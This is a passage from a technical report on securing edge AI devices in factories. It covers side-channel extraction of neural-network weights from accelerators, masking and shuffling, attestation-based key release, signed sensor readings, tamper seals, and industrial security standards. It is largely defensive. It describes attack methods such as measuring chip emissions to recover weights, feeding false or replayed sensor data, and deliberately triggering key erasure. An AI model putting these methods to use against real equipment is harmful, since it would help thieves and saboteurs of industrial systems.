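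The attack also worked better with ordinary photographs than with random pixels, because the network had learned to respond differently to different photographs. An attacker with recordings from the plant may therefore do better than one who feeds in noise, although recordings of a single healthy motor could still be too similar to one another.

Rounding is the other cause. A 16-bit floating-point number has only about three significant decimal digits, so the next number it can represent after 8 is about 8.008. If the running total is 8 and two candidate weights would add 0.001 and 0.003, the total stays at 8 in both cases and the signal is the same. Totals tend to grow as the chip adds more products, so the problem gets worse later in a sum. For the second weight in a sum, two neighbouring candidates gave the same total for about half of the inputs, and towards the end of the longest sums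 they did so for nearly all of them.

### What noise does to the attack

Qaiss and colleagues found a realistic level of noise by reproducing BarraCUDA's experiment in their simulation and adjusting the noise until their results matched BarraCUDA's. With about 12 million traces, the simulated attack exactly recovered 86 per cent of the first layer's weights and 76 per cent of the second layer's. It had the advantage of being given all the earlier weights.

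They then attacked a trained version of the network with ordinary images, and the attack had to rely on its own earlier guesses. With the same noise and the same number of traces, it recovered only 34 per cent of the first layer exactly and less than 2 per cent of the second. The first layer alone would therefore need well over ten million traces. The team changed the weights, the inputs and the handling of errors together, so the result doesn't show which change hurt the attack most, but a real attacker would face all three. The noise level is an indirect estimate from one experiment, and better equipment could lower it. But it would have to fall a long way, because even with less than 2 per cent of the estimated noise, 800,000 traces weren't enough for a working copy of the small network.

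These results seem to contradict Brosch and colleagues, who state that the success of correlation analysis doesn't depend on the values of the weights, but both findings can be correct. Brosch and colleagues got much the same result with weights from a trained layer as with random ones, but they attacked a single layer, chose its inputs and used integers. Most of the difficulties in the newer study come from deep layers and rounding.

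The unsuccessful simulated attack on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 hours on one GPU, which would cost more than 5,000 dollars to rent. That is less than a second per weight, compared with five or six minutes for BarraCUDA, because the simulation had only 200,000 traces to process. The 9.5 years are therefore mainly due to noisy measurements. An attacker with cleaner traces would need fewer of them and less computing time.

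Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained network from an edge device's electromagnetic emissions. They leave open whether integer networks are easier to recover. This matters for factories because many small accelerators use 8-bit weights, as did the targets of Kraken and of BarraCUDA's attack on the Orin Nano. The chip multiplies weights by inputs and adds the products as 32-bit integers, which avoids rounding, so only the lack of variety in deep layers should remain an obstacle. The strongest evidence against full recovery therefore applies to floating-point models, and a plant shouldn't assume that it also applies to an 8-bit model with four or five layers.

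### When an approximate copy is enough

A copied network with thousands of slightly wrong weights can work as well as the original, whereas a cryptographic key with one wrong bit decrypts nothing. The rounding that prevents the attacker from telling two neighbouring weight values apart also makes the difference between them irrelevant for most inputs. Many networks also replace negative results with zero, which removes any error that leaves a result negative. When Qaiss and colleagues changed a single weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80 per cent of the totals were unchanged only a few steps later in the sum.

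The copy of the eight-layer network was markedly worse with 6,000 and 7,000 traces than with 5,000, because the attack had reversed the sign of all the weights that identified one class of image. As a result, the copy consistently misclassified images of that class. The attacker can detect this with a few labelled images and flip the signs back.

Images altered to mislead the approximate copy also misled the original model, almost as often as images made using the exact weights. An attacker who wants to falsify a monitor's readings would therefore gain little from recovering the last few bits of each weight.

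An attacker who recovers only some of the layers can keep those and train the rest. In the noise-free tests, the more layers the team had recovered, the fewer labelled images it needed to reach the original model's accuracy. This could help a former employee who has some of the plant's inspection images, but too few to train a model from scratch.

The reverse case may be more common, because many developers retrain only part of a public model for their own purposes. Horvath and colleagues point out in Kraken that an attacker who knows the public model needs to recover only the part that changed. If a company has retrained only the last layers of a public network to recognise its own welds, the attacker can calculate the inputs to those layers exactly, with no errors carried forward from earlier layers. The attacker then has fewer weights to recover, but each would still not be easy to recover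 because the inputs would still vary little.

### Masking and shuffling

Masking splits each secret number into random parts that add up to it. The chip might split a weight of 3 into −4 and 7 in one run and into 12 and −9 in the next. It multiplies each part by the input, keeps separate totals and combines them only at the end. Neither total on its own has a fixed relation to the weight, so an attacker learns nothing by comparing it with predictions. An attacker can still combine the signals of both parts, but this usually takes far more traces.

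Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications. The step that replaces negative results with zero is harder still, because the chip must determine whether a number is negative without recombining its parts. Masking therefore requires extensive changes to the hardware, according to *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), so a factory can't add it to a device it already owns.

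Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications in every run. If a sum has nine products, the one an attacker is looking for will occur at a particular moment in only one run out of nine. As a rule of thumb, this cuts the correlation to a ninth and multiplies the number of traces needed by 81, because that number grows with the inverse square of the correlation. Attackers can reduce the factor to about nine by adding up the signal from all nine moments. The random order also changes the running total that they need for their predictions.

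Reordering adds less overhead than doubling the arithmetic, but it works best on a chip that does multiplications one at a time. Kurian and colleagues consider it incompatible with GPUs and similar accelerators, which do many at once. The supplier could add it in software on microcontrollers, which are also the devices where correlation analysis needs the fewest traces.

Horvath and colleagues suggest a measure for 16-bit models that adds less computation. At the end of each sum, the network adds a constant called the bias. If the chip started the running total with the bias instead of zero, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from tens of thousands to billions. This wouldn't require extra arithmetic, since it only moves an addition from the end to the beginning. It doesn't work for 8-bit models on the Jetson because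 their biases have a different number format. Device owners can't make the change themselves because the code is part of Nvidia's software.

### A retrofit for Google's Edge TPU

The Edge TPU, a small Google accelerator, runs only 8-bit models and offers no way to change how it computes, so Kurian and colleagues changed the model instead. They trained several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights, and any version of one layer works with any version of the next. An extra term in the training objective pushes the versions apart. The device picks a version of each layer at random for every run, so the signal no longer comes from one fixed set of weights.

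The chip can't follow a conditional instruction such as "if version two, then", so for some layers it multiplies every stored version except the chosen one by zero. For convolutional layers, which make up most of an image network, it has to spend time computing every version in random order and then discard the results it doesn't need.

| Model | Versions | Change in accuracy | Time per run | Model size | Training time |
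|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, both layers | 2 | +0.6 points | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |
| Handwritten digits, both layers | 8 | −0.5 points | 5.1 times | 4.3 times | 30 times |
| Small photographs, all layers | 2 | −0.5 points | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | −0.3 points | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | 2.7 times |

The loss of accuracy is small enough to ignore in most uses, but the delay matters for some jobs. EfficientNet slowed from 51 images per second to 16, which could be too slow for a camera above a fast conveyor. A bearing wears out over weeks, so its monitor could easily take three times as long to produce each result.

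The benefit is harder to judge, because Kurian and colleagues did not try to steal any weights. They used a statistical test that compares traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs, where a score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. With two versions of each layer, the score for the second layer of the digit model fell from 312 to 101, but the first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152. The team attributes the first layer's result to the input data, which the method isn't meant to hide. The test can't show how well that layer's weights are protected.

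The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a fall from 312 to 101 means that an observer needs about nine and a half times as many traces to see the leak equally clearly. For the two protected layers of EfficientNet, the same calculation gives factors of about 12 and 4. These factors would lengthen BarraCUDA's one day of recording on the Orin Nano to between four days and two weeks, which would discourage some attackers but not one who has the device at home.

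The interchangeable versions central to the design also create a weakness, because a thief needs only one version of each layer to have a working model. With three versions, each is used in a third of the runs, and the rule of thumb for shuffling suggests that an attack needs about nine times as many traces, which is in line with the measured results.

With eight versions and a much stronger push to make them differ, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, but that test used only 20,000 traces. The same leak would score almost four times as high with the 300,000 traces that BarraCUDA and Kraken needed to recover an average 8-bit weight.

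Applying the retrofit requires the training data, so usually only the monitor's supplier can do it. The retrofit can be worth requesting if the devices are already installed and the model is valuable. The plant should then ask how many more traces an attacker would need, since a supplier may describe the protection only as "hiding leakage".

### On the line or on a bench

None of these teams measured a device on a working production line, and their methods suggest that doing so unnoticed would be difficult. BarraCUDA needed an open device with its heatsink removed, as well as a fan, a probe in a fixed position and a recording instrument, for between one and ten days. A maintenance contractor can explain a cabinet left open for an hour but would struggle to explain one left open for a week. Horvath and colleagues note in the Kraken paper that a close probe is much harder to hide than a distant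 antenna, and that a GPU without its normal cooling may overheat and shut down, which would end the attack and probably bring a technician.

The attacker also needs to know the model's inputs. On the production line, these come from the sensor, so the attacker would have to record the exact sensor data alongside the emissions, for instance with a second device on the sensor bus. To recover 8-bit weights, the attacker has to choose inputs that are mostly zeros. The monitor would then receive false data for the whole period, which even a simple check for flat signals should detect.

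How often a machine runs its model also limits how fast an attacker can collect traces. The dairy valve monitor filled a little over three frames of readings per second, so it could run its model no more often than that. At that rate, collecting three million traces would take ten days, and 20 million would take ten weeks. If a model receives one temperature reading every ten minutes, collecting 300,000 traces would take almost six years.

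An attacker who has the device on a bench avoids these problems. They can feed in any inputs as fast as the device accepts them, and no one is there to question what has been done to the fan. The device only has to start and run its model, which a Jetson with an encrypted disk does by itself. The attacker can also buy an identical computer to practise on. The realistic targets are therefore a stolen monitor, a spare, a unit sent away for repair, or one that the plant has replaced and forgotten.

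An attacker who has a Jetson in hand would probably measure its emissions only if the owner had blocked the easier methods. On a device without the latest updates, the start-up flaw that ONEKEY found gives access to the whole disk, and reading the weights from memory yields an exact copy of every layer. Measuring emissions takes days or weeks and has so far recovered only the first layer or two.

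A side-channel attack may be more worthwhile against a microcontroller whose maker has blocked access to its flash storage. Its model is small and has few layers, it may do its multiplications one at a time, and the attacker can measure its power draw without a precisely placed probe. Fillo's team recovered a single weight from power measurements on a development board that it had programmed itself. Recovering all the weights of a commercial vibration monitor would take much more work, but the 9.5 years and the depth of ResNet-18 would not be obstacles.

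## Defences a factory can use and the gaps they leave

Many of the protections described so far have to come from a chip designer or the monitor's supplier, but a factory can decide how it buys, installs, checks and repairs its edge inference devices. Official guidance on running AI on such devices has also been available since July 2026.

### What the Canadian guidance recommends

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, wrote the guidance for organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI at the edge of a network, on devices such as industrial gateways, controllers and smart sensors. The guidance took effect on 15 July 2026 but is not legally binding.

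For hardware, the Centre recommends secure boot, disk encryption and a trusted execution environment where the device has one. Owners should treat models and configuration files as critical software by signing them and having the device check each signature before loading the file. Alarm thresholds need this protection as much as weights do. In one of the Centre's examples, an attacker raises the trigger of a pressure alarm from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. Where possible, the encryption should also tie each model to a single device, so that a copy is useless elsewhere.

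Security staff should collect hashes of each device's firmware and model, along with attestation results, sensor health and statistics on the model's runs. They should sign these logs and store them locally while the connection is down. The Centre asks less of smaller organisations, but they should still set an alert for any change in a software version or hash.

The Centre also tells owners to test their safeguards with false sensor data and to provide a fallback that doesn't depend on the AI, such as an emergency stop. For a factory, the fallback may be the most valuable recommendation, because it limits the damage from a false reading however the attacker produced it.

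The guidance is weaker on the sensor itself. It lists sensor health as something to record but doesn't explain how to measure it, and a replayed recording of a healthy motor would pass most simple checks. It also doesn't cover locks, seals or wiring checks after a repair.

The Centre advises smaller organisations to quarantine a device automatically after basic warning signs, such as a spike in processor use. An attacker could then disable a motor monitor just by causing a spike. Unless the motor has a fallback, it is safer to alert a person and leave the monitor running.

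### Rules for device makers and for plants

IEC 62443-4-2 is an international standard for the components of industrial control systems. According to the German security company PHYSEC, part 4 of the IEC 62443 series is aimed mainly at manufacturers, and another part covers whole installations, including access control.

Two of the standard's requirements directly concern physical access, one covering tamper resistance and detection and the other covering diagnostic and test interfaces. These interfaces include the debug ports that developers use to read a chip's memory and control its processor. CIP, a project that maintains Linux for industrial equipment, notes that tamper resistance needs hardware support, so a software update can't add it to an existing monitor. The standard lists notification of a tampering attempt as a separate enhancement, so a buyer who wants the device to raise an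 alarm should ask for this enhancement by name.

A plant can bind a supplier to the ISA/IEC 62443 standard by writing it into the purchase contract. *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024) recommends the second of the standard's four security levels as a baseline, partly because components at that level protect their test interfaces and let the plant limit what each worker can do.

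The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds companies that sell digital products in the EU. It covers finished products and separately sold components that have a direct or indirect data connection, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Both a Jetson module and a monitor built around one are covered. A plant that only buys and uses the monitor has no manufacturer's duties under the Act, although other laws may require it to protect its systems.

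Under the Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, but the main obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A flaw that researchers have only demonstrated on their own device, like the one ONEKEY found in the Jetson, would probably not count as actively exploited.

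The Act requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", in the wording reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025). It doesn't specify how well a monitor must resist physical tampering, so much depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. The European standards meant to fill in the details were still missing in July 2026. A draft amendment would delay the 2026 deadlines for writing them by two months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026).

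| | Whom it binds | Physical access | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian guidance | Nobody | Protects stored models and keys, but omits locks and wiring | In effect since 15 July 2026 |
| IEC 62443-4-2 | Suppliers, if a contract or law requires it | Tamper resistance and detection, test interfaces | In use, with a European amendment in draft |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers and others who sell the product | General duty to prevent unauthorised access and manipulation | Reporting duty in force, main obligations from 11 December 2027 |

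### Releasing the model's key only to an approved device

Attestation lets a device prove which software it is running. A plant can use it to decide whether a motor monitor gets the key to its encrypted model:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key into a protected part of the chip and gives the plant the matching public key, which can check the device's signatures but not create them.
2. At every start, the device computes a hash of each piece of software before running it.
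3. The monitor asks a server for the model's key, and the server replies with a new random number.
4. The protected part of the chip signs the hashes together with that number, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved ones. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only this device can decrypt.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a similar arrangement, in which the model's owner sets the conditions and a separate authority holds the keys.

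Disk encryption alone doesn't protect a stolen Jetson-based monitor, because the device can unlock its own disk. If the monitor instead gets the key from a server and keeps it only in working memory, the key is lost soon after a thief unplugs the monitor. However, after a power cut the monitor can't run its model until it reaches the server. The plant can keep the server on site in a locked room with backup power, and give the monitor a simple vibration limit that works without the model.

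In Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026), key release works like a renewable lease that expires when new evidence no longer matches the approved state. A shorter lease stops an altered device sooner but makes the plant more dependent on the server. Ending the lease does not recover weights that someone has already copied.

The protection depends on what the list of hashes covers. In ONEKEY's attack, the signed start-up script was unchanged and only its settings were false. If the device had measured the script but not the settings, the hashes would have matched and the server would have released the key. A buyer should therefore ask whether the measurements include settings and the accelerator's software. An approved device can also load a model that someone tampered with earlier, so Microsoft recommends separate evidence of where each model came from.

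Oesch and colleagues add that a hash from an untrusted application proves little, and that even a reliable hash shows only that the right model was on the device when the hash was computed. It doesn't show that the device used that model for a later result.

Even perfect attestation checks only the device's software and hardware state, not whether a sensor reading is true. If someone has swapped the accelerometer cables of two motors, every hash is correct, the server releases the key and the model analyses the wrong motor. An interposer on the sensor bus or an altered amplifier inside the sensor also leaves the hashes unchanged. Microsoft leaves this to "physical controls" but doesn't say which ones.

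### Sensors that sign their readings

A sensor can sign its data before they reach the bus. Saito (2025), in *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain*, proposes this for data that pass through services the user doesn't trust. On the motor, the processor would check the signature before giving the readings to the model. An interposer could still delay or block readings, but it couldn't change them unnoticed. If the signed data include the time or a counter, the interposer also couldn't pass off old readings as new.

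Signing every vibration reading would take too long. On the microcontroller used in the VECODI study described below, one signature takes 230 milliseconds, and an accelerometer sampling 12,000 times per second produces almost 2,800 readings in that time. Saito therefore has the sensor sign only at intervals. Each reading contains a hash of the one before, so one signature protects the whole chain.

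Each reading also contains the hash of an earlier one, so that a lost reading doesn't break the chain. If that link goes back three steps, the chain survives the loss of two readings in a row. In simulations with 10,000 readings, longer links helped, but going beyond about ten steps added little. Saito also records hashes on a public blockchain so that nobody can rewrite the history later. A plant that trusts its own log server can do without the blockchain.

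The sensor signs the output of its analog-to-digital converter, so the signature doesn't cover anything that happens before the conversion. If someone moves an accelerometer from a worn motor to a healthy one, it will sign accurate readings from the wrong machine. If someone alters the amplifier or connects a false voltage, the sensor will sign the false result. Saito acknowledges that the method verifies the reported data and not the device's behaviour, and therefore assumes a tamper-evident sensor, on which any unauthorised change is detectable.

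That assumption is hard to meet in a factory. A sealed housing doesn't reveal a Trojan installed before sealing, and a person can move the whole sensor without breaking the seal. Saito suggests deriving the key from tiny manufacturing differences in the chip, which are very hard to copy. This would expose a counterfeit sensor, but not a genuine chip connected to an altered amplifier. Including the sensor's location in the signed data wouldn't help much either, because satellite positioning can't reliably tell apart two motors side by side indoors.

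### Proof that the model produced the result

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, June 2026) addresses the snapshot problem on a cheap microcontroller. Its system proves that a particular program and model produced a particular result.

Before each run, a small protected area of the chip makes sure no other software can reach the program and model. It also switches off interrupts, the signals that let other tasks break in. The program then reads the sensor and runs the model without a pause. Afterwards, the protected area signs the result, the identity of the program and model, and a counter that prevents reuse of an old proof. The recipient can check the proof without seeing the sensor data.

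| Step | Time | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model without protection | 1,160.93 ms | Every run |
| Extra time for isolation | 0.83 ms | Every run |
| Signing the proof | 230.38 ms | Every run that needs a proof |
| Preparing the protected program | 76.57 ms | Usually once per session |
| Authorising a user | 457.03 ms | When permissions change |

Kiri and colleagues put the overhead at 0.07 per cent, which excludes the time spent signing results because they assume that any comparable system would also have to sign them. In a plant whose monitor doesn't yet sign its results, each run would take about 20 per cent longer. This delay hardly matters when monitoring a bearing that wears out over weeks.

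Switching off interrupts for more than a second is a bigger obstacle. A chip that also controls the motor can't leave other events unhandled for that long, and a monitor that collects its readings through interrupts would need another way to collect them. Kiri and colleagues suggest adding an existing method that permits interrupts, but they haven't done so.

The protected area contains only 1,523 lines of code, an advantage over the 34,865 it would contain if the whole inference program ran there. The Jetson flaws show how much damage a single mistake in trusted start-up code can do.

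In the tests, the team encrypted only the last three layers, about half of a 76-kilobyte model, and left the rest readable in flash storage, though the design can encrypt the whole model. The model's owner can also limit the number of runs to make copying through queries harder, but a monitor that runs once per second needs 31.5 million runs a year. A limit that high would offer little protection, because Won and colleagues repaired damaged copies with only 10,000 pictures.

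Kiri and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, fault injection and changes to the hardware. Their claim that a valid proof guarantees an untampered input therefore holds only against malicious software. In their demonstration, a camera sent images to the board over a serial link. An interposer in that link could replace the images without invalidating the proof.

### Locks, seals and checks after maintenance

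There seem to be no published trials of how well seals, a second technician or wiring checks protect factory sensors. The case for these defences rests on what the attacks require and how people in factories behave.

A locked cabinet keeps out passers-by and delays an intruder, but it doesn't stop a maintenance worker who has the key. A door switch that records every opening is more useful against insiders, because the plant can compare the record with its work orders and ask about any opening that doesn't match one.

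A numbered seal shows that somebody has opened something, but it doesn't stop them. Technicians open cabinets so often that broken seals on the doors would soon be useless as a sign of tampering. Seals work better on parts that people rarely need to touch, such as the monitor's housing, the cover over the sensor terminals and the accelerometer's mounting. Someone other than the technician who did the work must record and check the seal numbers.

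In two-person maintenance, a second person watches any work on the sensor or the monitor. Ideally, the two work for different employers, because colleagues under the same production pressure may well agree on a shortcut. The German surveys of bypassed safety devices showed that even superiors may tolerate one. The second person's time is expensive, which is a reason to reserve this rule for machines whose failure would be dangerous or very costly.

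The second person also has to know what the wiring should look like. The plant can photograph it from the same position at installation and after every job, and store the pictures where the maintenance team can't replace them. Comparing the photographs can reveal an extra box or a re-routed cable, but not a change inside a sensor.

A technician can check a vibration channel after a repair by lightly tapping the motor's housing and watching whether the right channel responds. This exposes swapped cables, a disconnected sensor, a sensor on the wrong motor and a replayed recording. Whenever the motor stops, the plant can do a similar test without extra work by checking that the reported vibration drops at the same moment. Neither test will find a dormant Trojan or an interposer that passes on the real signal most of the time.

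The supplier usually has to secure the debug port. IriusRisk's *IEC 62443 Example 6* lists three typical settings: no debugging, a secured mode and an open port. Disabling the port is safest, but it makes faults harder to diagnose. If the port uses the secured mode, the plant should ask who can unlock it and whether one key opens every device.

### Erasing the key when someone opens the device

Some devices delete their keys when a switch or light detector senses that the housing is open. A small battery keeps the detector working without mains power. Once the key is gone, a thief has only encrypted weights. Deleting the key could stop an attacker who has to remove the heatsink to measure the chip's emissions, but not one who exploits a start-up flaw through the external connectors. Chipmakers are also working on defences against attacks on the chip itself. AMD is adding protection to the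 back of its silicon, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026).

False alarms are disruptive because the device can't undo the erasure. Years of vibration and heat, an aging battery or a repair that a technician forgot to announce can all set off the detector on a motor monitor. If a plant had 200 monitors and each erased its key by mistake once every 20 years on average, ten monitors a year would lose their models, and somebody would have to inspect each one before giving it a new key.

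An attacker can also trigger the erasure on purpose. Oesch and colleagues warn that this could shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. Anyone with a screwdriver could disable the motor's model within seconds. This is far easier than building a Trojan, and a contractor might do it to hide a worn bearing.

The monitor should therefore erase only the model's key, and it should alert the control room at once. A simple vibration limit and the log should keep working. If the model is lost, the plant should inspect the motor as well as the monitor. If the supplier can't separate these functions, an alarm without erasure is better for most motors.

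Erasing keys makes more sense when a device leaves the plant. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends destroying them when an owner retires a device, which also protects against theft from a box of old spares. It also recommends remotely wiping lost or stolen devices, but the command can't reach a monitor that a thief keeps offline.

### Limiting the damage from one captured device

If every monitor uses the same password or key, a thief who opens one can impersonate the rest. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore recommends a unique identity for each AI system and credentials that expire quickly. Oesch and colleagues add that no device should be able to sign updates for the others. A plant that copies one prepared disk to a whole production line has to give each copy its own identity and credentials.

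Giving each device its own encryption key doesn't help once a thief has the decrypted weights, because identical models have identical weaknesses. The supplier could train a different model for each device, using different starting values, data or network structures. It is not yet known whether this would protect a fleet, because inputs that mislead one model often mislead others trained separately. Oesch and colleagues propose measuring how well an attack built from one or more captured devices works on the remaining ones. They expect the benefit to shrink with each device the attacker captures. Someone would also have to train, test and update each model.

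A less demanding defence is to change the stored weights without changing what the model does. For example, in a network that replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the device can double all the weights leading into one unit, along with its bias, and halve the weights leading out of it. Choosing new factors at every start would make it harder for an attacker to combine side-channel recordings from different days. However, a stolen copy would work just as well, and rounding could change the results of an 8-bit model.

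The supplier can also hide a different fingerprint in each device's model. If a copy turns up at a competitor, the fingerprint may show which device it came from, and that would help in a dispute with a repair company. The fingerprint can't stop a thief from using the copy in private.

A central server can flag any monitor that stops sending data, restarts without a work order or reports an unexpected model hash. It can also send canary inputs, test data with known answers. A tampered device may detect them and answer correctly. Canaries also bypass the sensor, so they can't reveal a swapped cable. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends immediate action for serious events, such as a failed integrity check, and a later review of minor anomalies so that staff don't start to ignore alerts.

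### What to buy first

| Defence | False sensor data | Weight extraction | Hardware implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback independent of the model | Limits the damage | No effect | Limits the damage |
| Second measurement with separate wiring, and residual tests | Limits the error an attacker can hide | No effect | Limits the error, unless implants control both signals |
| Photographs and tap test | Finds swapped, moved or dead sensors | No effect | Finds visible additions |
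| Locks, seals and second technician | Makes tampering harder to hide | Makes theft of the device harder | Makes installation harder to hide |
| Updates, secure boot and closed debug ports | No effect on the wiring | Block known routes to the disk and memory | No effect on the sensor bus |
| Key release after attestation | No effect | Protects a device stolen and switched off | No effect |
| Key erasure on opening | No effect, and can disable the model | Protects a device that someone opens | May reveal an opened monitor, but not a changed cable |
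| Signed readings | Stop changes after the converter | No effect | Stop an interposer from changing data, but not an altered sensor |
| Verifiable inference (prototype) | Exposes results forged by software | Protects the encrypted layers in storage | No effect |
| Memory encryption and masking | No effect | Make reading or measuring the weights harder | No effect |
| Separate keys and differing models | May limit reuse of an attack | Limit what one device reveals | No effect |

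The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests starting with one real device and asking what it decides, which inputs it uses, what happens if it fails and what fallback exists. Suppose the motor's monitor issues work orders based on a single accelerometer. A seized bearing would stop the line for a day, and the plant no longer has a fixed maintenance schedule to fall back on. The model is similar to those anyone can train from public recordings.

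This plant's biggest problem is that it has no fallback, so the first purchase should be a temperature cut-out on the bearing, wired directly to the motor's controls. It would stop the motor when the bearing overheats, regardless of the model's output. But the cut-out acts late, so a technician should also measure the vibration with a handheld meter every few months. The plant can start the tap tests and photographs immediately, since they need staff time but almost no equipment.

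The next priority is a second signal that reaches the monitor by a different route. If the PLC already records the motor's current or speed, the plant needs only software to compare the signals. Seals for the accelerometer and its terminals cost little, and the plant can add them at the same time.

The plant shouldn't spend much on protecting these weights, because the model is of little value to a thief. It should install the updates, ask the supplier about debug ports and default keys, and wipe old monitors before disposing of them. Key erasure would help protect the model but add a new way to disable the monitor.

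For a camera that inspects welds with a model trained on years of the plant's own pictures, releasing the model's decryption key only after the device passes attestation would be a high priority. If the PLC stops the motor automatically when the model reports a fault, false alarms also cause costly stoppages, so the plant should require a second signal to confirm the fault before the PLC acts. The temperature cut-out should still be able to stop the motor on its own.
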